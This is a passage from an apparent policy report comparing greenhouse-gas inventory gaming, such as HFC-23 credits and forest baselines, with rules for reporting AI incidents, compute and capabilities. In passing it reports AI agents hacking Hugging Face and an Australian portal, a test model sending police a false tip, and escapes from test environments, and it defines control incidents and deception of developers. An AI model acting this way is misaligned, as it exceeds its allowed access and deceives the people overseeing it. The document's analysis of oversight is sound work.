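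Destroying HFC-23 cost about 22 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and a credit for that tonne could sell for as much as $16, according to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* Nineteen HFC-23 projects accounted for half of the Clean Development Mechanism's credits.

The UN's rules were meant to limit the temptation. A factory could claim credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its past level, and only for HFC-23 up to 3 per cent of that output. But many factories could keep HFC-23 below 3 per cent. A factory making 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year would have 150 tonnes of HFC-23 to destroy if it ran carefully and kept the share to 1.5 per cent, but 300 tonnes if it let the share rise to 3 per cent. Using the conversion factor of 11,700 that applied at the time, the extra 150 tonnes would earn 1.76 million credits, which would be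 worth up to $28 million and cost about $0.4 million.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) compared the factories' own monitoring data over time and found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that several factories made exactly the amount of HCFC-22 that was eligible for credits each year, although their output had previously been lower or more variable.

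The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, publicly defended the method. Growing demand for air conditioners could explain high HCFC-22 output, but it doesn't explain why factories stopped at the limit for credits, or why they produced less HFC-23 when the credits stopped. Defenders have a better argument that the false credits may have been roughly cancelled out across all projects, because factories got no credit for destroying HFC-23 beyond what the rules allowed them to claim. Even so, some factories were paid to destroy gas they had no other reason to make.

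A UN technical panel confirmed the loopholes, and the mechanism's board suspended the method in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). The board later replaced it with one that set a much lower limit. The European Union, the main buyer, barred these credits from its carbon market in 2013.

China and India then announced their own programmes to destroy HFC-23. The two countries produced 75 per cent of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, according to *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020). If the programmes had worked as reported, global emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Instead, Stanley and colleagues found from air measurements that emissions rose to about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest ever. Researchers later used measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju to trace much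 of the increase to eastern China. Global emissions have since fallen somewhat but remain far above the expected level.

Stanley and colleagues suggest that either factories had not made all the reductions they reported, or other factories were making HCFC-22 without reporting it. If unreported factories caused the rise, the official records of the others could be correct. The air measurements show that about 309 Mt of carbon dioxide equivalent were missing from the accounts over three years, but they can't show who knew, because a faulty incinerator, a false log or a hidden factory could all produce the same readings. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting gases, also began requiring factories to destroy HFC-23 only in January 2020.

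### Choosing what to compare with

Countries measure their emissions cuts against a baseline, which governments have often been able to choose. Under the Kyoto Protocol, most industrialised countries had 1990 as their base year, but former communist countries could choose another. Poland chose 1988, before its heavy industry declined.

Australia won a rule that let countries whose land use and forests were a net source of emissions in 1990 add emissions from clearing land to their base year. Australia's land clearing had already fallen sharply by the time it signed. Suppose a country emitted roughly 130 Mt from clearing land in 1990 and 400 Mt from everything else. Australia's limit of 108 per cent of that total would allow 572 Mt. If emissions from clearing have already dropped to 60 Mt, emissions from everything else can grow by 28 per cent within the limit.

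Australia got credit for a fall in emissions that had happened before it promised anything. The government defended this by pointing out, correctly, that land clearing causes real emissions and that the treaty's public rules counted them in both the base year and later years.

Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own base years. In 2015, Japan promised to cut emissions by 26 per cent from their 2013 level by 2030. Its emissions were unusually high in 2013 because it had shut down its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident. Compared with 1990, the same target was a cut of about 18 per cent. Japan said that 2013 reflected its energy situation after the disaster, and it also gave the cut relative to 2005. Anyone with Japan's emissions inventory could work out the difference, so the choice of base year was at worst flattering presentation.

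Countries have subtler choices when they account for forests. For Kyoto's second period, from 2013 to 2020, most countries with targets set a forest reference level, which was a prediction of how much carbon their managed forests would absorb under existing policies. They earned credits if the forests absorbed more. Suppose a country's forests absorb 50 Mt a year, and it predicts that more logging will reduce this to 35 Mt. If the extra logging never happens, the country earns credits for 15 Mt a year even though its forests absorb no more than before.

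Governments had a reasonable explanation for using predictions. Trees planted after the Second World War were reaching the age for felling, and old trees grow more slowly. A country with such forests would compare badly with its past record even if its forestry had not changed. But when a country logged less than it had predicted, reviewers could not check whether the prediction had been sound. The negotiators therefore capped the credits at 3.5 per cent of base-year emissions, and experts reviewed the reference levels in advance. The European Union later based its members' levels on how they had actually managed their forests from 2000 to 2009, so that a government could not raise its credits by announcing plans to log more.

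Developing countries can also receive payments for keeping forests standing. Guyana, which had cut down very little of its forest, argued that measuring each country against its own past would reward those that had cleared theirs. It proposed a reference level halfway between its own rate of deforestation and the much higher average for tropical countries. Under that formula, its deforestation could have risen several times over and still counted as a reduction. Norway, which was paying, agreed to a reference level of this kind but reduced its payments if deforestation went above Guyana's recent rate.

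### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the reporter could choose | What it gained | What the checker could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-cut coal mines | Default or own samples | Fewer credits to buy, or more to sell | The company's samples and model |
| HFC-23 factories | How much gas to produce | Payments far above cost | The factory's own records |
| Forest reference levels | Assumptions about future logging | Credits towards a target | The government's forecast |

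In each case, the reporter had some discretion and something to gain, and the checker depended on the reporter for information. Underground coal mines have the same financial reasons to report low figures as open-cut mines, but they have to measure their methane, and their reports roughly match satellite data. An AI developer that runs its own capability evaluations and decides which results to publish would be much more like an open-cut mine.

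Removing the reward would also reduce gaming, but it would weaken the reasons to cut emissions. Kyoto's rules instead penalized poor methods by letting reviewers adjust a doubtful estimate to the country's disadvantage.

### Telling gaming from improvement

Countries also change methods and revise old figures when they improve their inventories. Queensland's default for open-cut mines rose by 35 per cent in 2023, after an analysis of more than 1,000 drill samples. Hail Creek's jump was probably an improvement too, and Chile's forest figures became more realistic when its compilers started using survey data. A ban on changing methods would have preserved these errors.

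Recalculating earlier years prevents a change of method from counting as progress towards a target measured from a past year. In the coal example, a new factor cut the country's reported mine emissions from 6.75 to 4.5 Mt. That would bring it no closer to a target of 40 per cent below 1990 for those mines, because the 1990 figure would fall too. Recalculation doesn't help with a limit fixed in tonnes. If the mines were limited to 5 Mt, the new factor alone would bring them under it, so regulators need to revise the limit along with the method. DCCEEW notes that Australia's regulator may do this when new official factors for gas flares change a site's emissions.

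The direction of the revisions is another clue. If many companies replace a default with their own measurements, some figures should go up unless the default was too high for all of them. Wright could not find any open-cut mine that had clearly chosen a factor above the default, and IEEFA later found only one, Hail Creek. This pattern is a reason to investigate, but it can't show which mines' figures are wrong.

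If all companies must adopt the same method by the same date, they can't switch only when it lowers their figure, but they may still choose where to drill. A regulator could pick the drilling sites, publish the sample data and require new samples as a mine gets deeper. Outside scientists could use the published data to repeat the calculation, though companies may object that the data are commercially valuable.

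The best safeguard is a measurement that the reporter doesn't control. The Climate Change Authority recommended compulsory checks from the air or the ground at Australian sites, and that companies be required to revise their estimates when the checks disagreed with them. Satellites can't yet reliably measure one site's yearly emissions, so they wouldn't be enough on their own. The government appointed an expert panel to study atmospheric measurements instead of requiring them at once. Peter Hannam reported in *Forging the Future* (2026) that a new study found considerable room to improve methane monitoring, especially at coal mines.

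## What do AI developers and governments have to report now?

Australian coal companies could choose how to estimate their methane, but they had to report a figure every year. AI developers don't have to file a comparable yearly report. Most of the laws that apply to them cover individual serious incidents, and the developer makes the initial judgment about whether an event was serious enough to report. Only the European Union also collects much information about computing power and capabilities.

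### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this group unless the European Commission accepts that it is an exception. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Because this notification covers the computing resources used in training, it is the nearest thing in AI law to the activity data used in climate reporting.

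Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of these models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
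- serious harm to property or the environment

These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The definition depends on harm, so it fits badly with AI agents that break into computers without hurting anyone. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Fischer and Presta (2026) note that it arguably excludes even the summer's best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. OpenAI reported the hack anyway. The AI Office found the report insufficient and is investigating.

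The AI Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more exact. Developers sign it voluntarily as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
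- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The report should analyze the root cause and include any data on near misses that seem connected to the incident. Near misses on their own do not trigger a report.

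The Code also covers capabilities. When signatories release a model, they send the AI Office a "model report" with the results of their capability evaluations and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. They update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This is the closest any current rule comes to a regular inventory, but each developer chooses most of its own tests, and the public may see only a summary.

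### American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would come under the EU's stricter rules but not California's.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report can be short, with the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally at the time.

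The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, either because someone stole or tampered with the model's weights or because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

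So someone could steal the weights of a leading model without creating a reportable incident if nobody was hurt. Fischer and Presta judge that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the definition. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, and the first may contain very little.

California also requires some reporting before an incident occurs. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation.

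New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but, according to Fischer and Presta, use essentially the same definition of a reportable event as California. Companies will therefore have to report events faster, but won't have to report many more of them. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

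A reporting deadline that starts at discovery helps little when a company discovers the incident late. One of Anthropic's test models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic noticed only in late September. Under a 72-hour rule, a developer in that position could report more than two months after the event and still meet the deadline.

### Washington's demands and guidance

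No federal law in the United States clearly requires developers to report a breakout. The government once collected some of this information under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report on the training of very large models and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

After a summer of incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. On 3 December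 the companies and the government agreed deadlines for the accord's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". No new rule backed the warning. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. One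 of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is designing the system companies will use to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules).

A day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It contains the most careful definitions so far and ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents.

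Under the guidance, a "control incident" happens when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and this breaks the limits its operator had set on the task or weakens people's means of overseeing it. The incident need not harm outsiders. If a hacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies regard its actions as instructed, so the trick is not the main cause of a control incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. The two can overlap, as when an agent hacks another company, but a control incident might instead involve an unauthorised payment or a robot arm.

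A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance includes channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. The guidance also advises developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen the controls before restarting.

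That would give an investigator far more information than California's short form. But the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies have left a standard severity score for future work. NIST also lists sharing incident information among its future tasks in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the October document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where companies test AI.

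The more openly a company explains what went wrong, the more useful its report is to anyone suing it. In November, the task force urged agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The proposal was part of a plan to limit the liability of companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks, so it might not protect a developer whose own model carried out the attack.

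Organizations that report may also care who reads their reports. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, handled NIST's part in the guidance. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this arrangement has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

Companies can also set their own rules. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026). OpenAI promised to disclose incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). That is faster than California's 15 days, but only OpenAI can enforce that promise.

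### China

China's deadlines are the shortest. Under the national rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a significant incident within an hour and most other network operators within four. A leak of more than a million people's personal data counts as significant. The operator must send a full account of the causes and the response within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

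The rules were written for attacks, faults and leaks that damage networks or data. They would probably not cover an agent that ignores its instructions without doing such damage, even if its behaviour is worrying.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly govern content. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. If it finds the service producing illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. Chinese regulators therefore learn about many AI services before or soon after launch. Other governments mainly see the published lists of registered services.

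### One event under each rule

| Rule | Who reports to whom | How fast | Follow-up | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Commission can demand information and impose fines | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, to the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Voluntary, in use |
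| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers, to state authorities | 72 hours | New oversight office in New York | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
| US task force's demand | AI developers, to federal officials | Immediately | Not yet settled | No law behind it |
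| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Organisations training or testing AI agents, to the three agencies | No legal deadline | Root-cause analysis and stronger controls | Voluntary |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators, to the authorities | Usually 1 to 4 hours | Full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident | In force |

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a medical supplier's server and copies some files, and nobody is hurt. In the United States this is plainly a control incident, which the developer may choose to report to the agencies. California would probably require no report, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a catastrophic risk. The text of the EU's AI Act leaves it unclear whether the developer must report, but a developer that signed the Code would have five days to report a serious breach. In China,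 the supplier would have to report a large enough breach within hours because its own network was affected.

If a firewall had blocked the agent's first attempt to leave the test, the attempt would probably be a near miss, and none of the binding rules in the table would require a report. Differences in the number of incidents reported in California, Brussels and Beijing would mostly reflect their different definitions of an incident.

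### The Hiroshima reports

The nearest thing to an international AI report comes from companies rather than governments. In 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, whose AI work now covers many non-member countries, built a reporting framework for the code and opened it in February 2025. Organisations answer questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers.

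The questions fall under seven themes: evaluating risk, managing risk and information security, transparency, governance and incident management, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. They are about practices, so an organisation might explain how it handles incidents without saying how many it had. A climate report written this way would describe how a country estimates its emissions but not give the estimates.

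The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, examined the 24 that had arrived by late November. It also drew on interviews with people involved and a survey of developers, researchers and others, which received 110 responses. Nine of the reporting organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. Many were telecoms operators, consultancies and data suppliers rather than frontier developers.

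Each organisation answered 39 open questions with no set length or format, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as AI developers and six mainly as AI users. About a third relied on cross-references to their own earlier answers. Bogen and colleagues concluded that this flexibility had attracted a wide range of organisations but made their reports hard to compare.

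The organisations filing reports also could not tell which readers to write for, since a company choosing a supplier, a researcher and a regulator would each want different details. The study recommends clarifying the intended audience, making the framework better known and strengthening verification. The OECD publishes and analyses the reports but does not check whether the answers are true.

There was some evidence that reporting helped companies internally. It could prompt improvements at those with less developed processes, and those with more developed ones could use it to coordinate their teams. Climate officials say similar things about preparing an inventory. As with the climate evidence, much of this comes from the organisations that took part. An earlier University of Tokyo study interviewed 11 of them and met objections when it proposed ranking or scoring the reports, although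 a ranking would have made comparison much easier.

The OECD launched version 2.0 in late May 2026. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one does it. The form is simpler, partly to attract smaller companies, and includes questions about AI agents. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counted 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. This suggests that interest has grown, but some of the reports may come from organisations that had already filed, since the OECD encourages yearly updates. The OECD will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

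The new format's questions on agents yield figures that nobody could have calculated reliably from the first round's free text. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of these, or 77 per cent, reported specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to the tools, data and systems it could reach. These broader assessments matter because an agent's access determines much of the damage it can do.

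Tick-boxes address the complaint about comparability better than the other two complaints. They standardise what an organisation says about itself, but a careful tester and a careless one can tick the same box. The reports are also still written for a broad audience. Many developers cannot take part, because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or its partner body on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. China meets none of these conditions, so companies based there cannot file.

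### A common format for incidents

The OECD has also tried to standardise incident reports. Its 2024 definitions distinguish an AI incident, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The harms covered are similar to those in the EU's AI Act but broader, including harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. A near miss would usually count as a hazard, and so might a weakness spotted before anything happened.

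*Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which the OECD published in February 2025, lists 29 items that a report could contain, including the type of harm, its severity and details of the AI system. Only seven are mandatory. This is a little like the climate system's allowance for countries with less data, because a small regulator could fill in the minimum and a larger one could add the rest. But the framework does not grade evidence, so a company that guessed at the cause of an incident could fill in the same box as one that spent a month reconstructing it from logs.

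The format is voluntary, and governments do not have to send completed forms to any international body. The OECD's own incident monitor gathers cases from news reports, so it will miss most of what happens inside companies until someone discloses it.

### What governments tell one another

Governments have no general duty to tell each other about their companies' computing power, capabilities or incidents. A group of 57 countries and one region supported the Hiroshima process as of January 2026, but companies and other organisations file the reports.

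The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires each state that joins to report to the others within two years, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty. The treaty is about protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a government could report fully without mentioning any AI model. States can also leave out activities that protect their national security, which are likely to involve the most sensitive information about capabilities.

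Some governments also work together to test the models themselves. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published some of the results. A wider network of government institutes, which includes Japan, the EU and Kenya but not China, has run joint exercises to compare testing methods. This work is voluntary, and a government that finds something alarming does not have to share it.

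National reporting laws do little to fill the gap. California's law, for instance, lets state authorities pass incident reports to the federal government but makes no provision for sharing them with foreign governments. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government statistics portal in 2026, OpenAI itself told Australia, a month after discovering the breach.

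## What would an AI inventory count?

If governments exchanged AI reports, they would have no way to add them up. Greenhouse gas inventories can combine emissions from cattle, coal mines and landfills into one total because compilers express every gas in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Carbon dioxide equivalent, the unit in climate inventories, is partly a convention. A tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide when warming is compared over a century, but about 84 over twenty years, because methane breaks down much faster. Governments chose the century. Either way, though, the two gases trap heat in the same atmosphere, scientists can measure how much, and the last tonne of the year does about as much damage as the first. It is hard to find anything in AI with those properties. Computing power comes closest, at least as something to measure.

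### How to count calculations

Developers that offer models in the EU already have to estimate the computing power that goes into training, because the AI Act's stricter rules start at 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) describe two ways of doing it. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of a chip × average utilisation

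Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so the developer gets 40 per cent of that:

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations

The other method ignores the chips and works from the model's size and the amount of data. For the usual kind of large language model, the approximation is:

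training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, each parameter needs about two calculations to process the text and four more to work out how the model should change. If the developer's model has a trillion parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens, the result is again 1.2 × 10²⁶:

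6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations

Developers may use any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. With an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁶. That is much more precise than the default estimate for mine methane, which could be wrong by a factor of two, but it would still leave some doubt about whether the model had crossed California's threshold of 10²⁶.

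Larger errors are easy to make. A chip's peak speed roughly doubles when it works with numbers half as long, so a developer that looked up the speed for the wrong number format would be off by about a factor of two. The size formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many models use only some of theirs. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the answer would be 1.2 × 10²⁵.

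*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, found no standard way of measuring compute across different kinds of model. It recommends that developers report two estimates made by different methods, since a wide gap between them would suggest a mistake or an omission. Climate inventory compilers do something similar with carbon dioxide from fuel, which they can estimate from either energy supply or energy consumption.

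### What belongs in the count

Most of the disagreement is about which calculations to include. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses an AI model to write 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation used to write all 100. The developer may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and synthetic data that anyone can download. Read literally, the exception for synthetic data would let a developer lower its figure by putting its own synthetic data online.

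The developer may also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose the model in the example, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, is used to train a small one that needs only 5 × 10²⁴. The small model falls below the EU's threshold, though much of its ability comes from the parent. The Commission can still apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, but it would first have to know that the model was unusually capable.

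The rule for counting a combined model's compute can change the total tenfold. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission's guidelines appear to require the sum, 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest single model's compute, 10²⁵, because combining models mostly pools abilities they already had. They admit that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, whose compute would go uncounted.

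These are accounting problems, and climate inventories already have conventions that solve many like them, such as counting petrol where it is sold. If governments adopted common conventions for compute, they could compare their figures and even add them together.

### Why compute does not convert into risk

Adding up compute would measure activity, not risk. To convert the total into risk, governments would need a figure for expected harm per calculation, equivalent to an emission factor, and there are good reasons to think nobody could determine one.

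Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next word. Compute is also a fair guide to a model's average score over many tests, but a poor guide to its performance on any single task. The danger often comes from a single task, such as getting past one difficult step in making a pathogen.

The relationship also changes over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations. A factor measured in 2024 would therefore understate the risk of a model trained in 2026. Small amounts of compute can also matter a great deal after the main training. When the research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model to prefer more useful answers, the extra training took about 5 × 10²⁰ calculations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of what went into the original model. Its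 average test score rose modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, including ones that matter for risk.

Adding up training compute can also mislead. Five coal mines that each release 100,000 tonnes of methane warm the climate as much as one that releases 500,000. But one model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ calculations could probably do things that none of five models trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ each could, even though the total compute is the same.

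Finally, harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards the developer has added, and how well hospitals, banks and software companies can defend themselves. A model that was dangerous when it came out may be less so once defenders have equally good tools. Erben and colleagues say the link between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission itself considers training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

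Compute is more useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Erben and colleagues would use a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they suggest reviewing it twice a year. This use is sensible because compute is available as a measure before a model exists, but the selected models would still need to be examined.

### One model, many scores

Capability evaluations measure something nearer to risk. Their weakness is that the result depends heavily on how the testers set up the test, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. This is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of one OpenAI model under two setups and six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model works on a problem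 before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. An honest tester could therefore report a score anywhere from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent for the same model. The model also did worse on low effort than on none.

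OpenAI had found the same thing with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the effect of keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize now publishes labelled scores from both setups. It uses the standard setup to test every company's model under the same conditions, and the adapted one to find out what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. For a report on risk, the higher score probably matters more, because somebody who wants to misuse a model will use whatever settings work best. But a regulator comparing two companies needs the standard score.

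Dangerous-capability tests involve further choices, such as which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. If a model breaks into a test server on one attempt in ten, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore report 10 per cent and 88 per cent.

Testers also have to replace a test once models score 100 per cent, because it can no longer show whether a newer model is better. Replacing it breaks the series of comparable results. A compiler who changes an emission factor can recalculate earlier years from old coal statistics, but an evaluator who changes a test has to run all the old models again, which is possible only if they are still available.

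The research group Epoch AI gets around this partly by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, a score of 154, with a range of about 152 to 158. A scale like this helps to show trends. The best score grew about 90 per cent faster over the last two years than over the two before, with the change coming in April 2024. Growth on a different measure, from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also sped up that year, but in October and by 40 per cent, less than half as much.

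A high rank on the index doesn't guarantee good work. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI gave six recent models, including the two at the top of the index, tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. An inventory also can't add up index scores, because two models that each score 150 don't make 300 units of anything.

### A company's own yardstick

Developers have started to publish measures that they design themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development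 in August 2026. In February the figure had been under 1 per cent.

That is a striking rise, and the comparison over time may be reasonable because Anthropic measured both months. Comparing Anthropic with another company is harder, because the estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and developers have no agreed way of deciding what counts as a piece of work or when an AI leads it. If a company completes 1,000 pieces of work in a month, its AI might lead 260 that take two hours each, while people lead the other 740, which take 20 hours each. The AI has then led 26 per cent of the work by number but only about 3 per cent by hours. A rival with the same mix of work could publish the share by hours and look far less automated.

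Outside experts have found such evidence hard to interpret even when they could see it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about how the company used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-judged answers to such questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more confidential material, but much of it still had several plausible interpretations.

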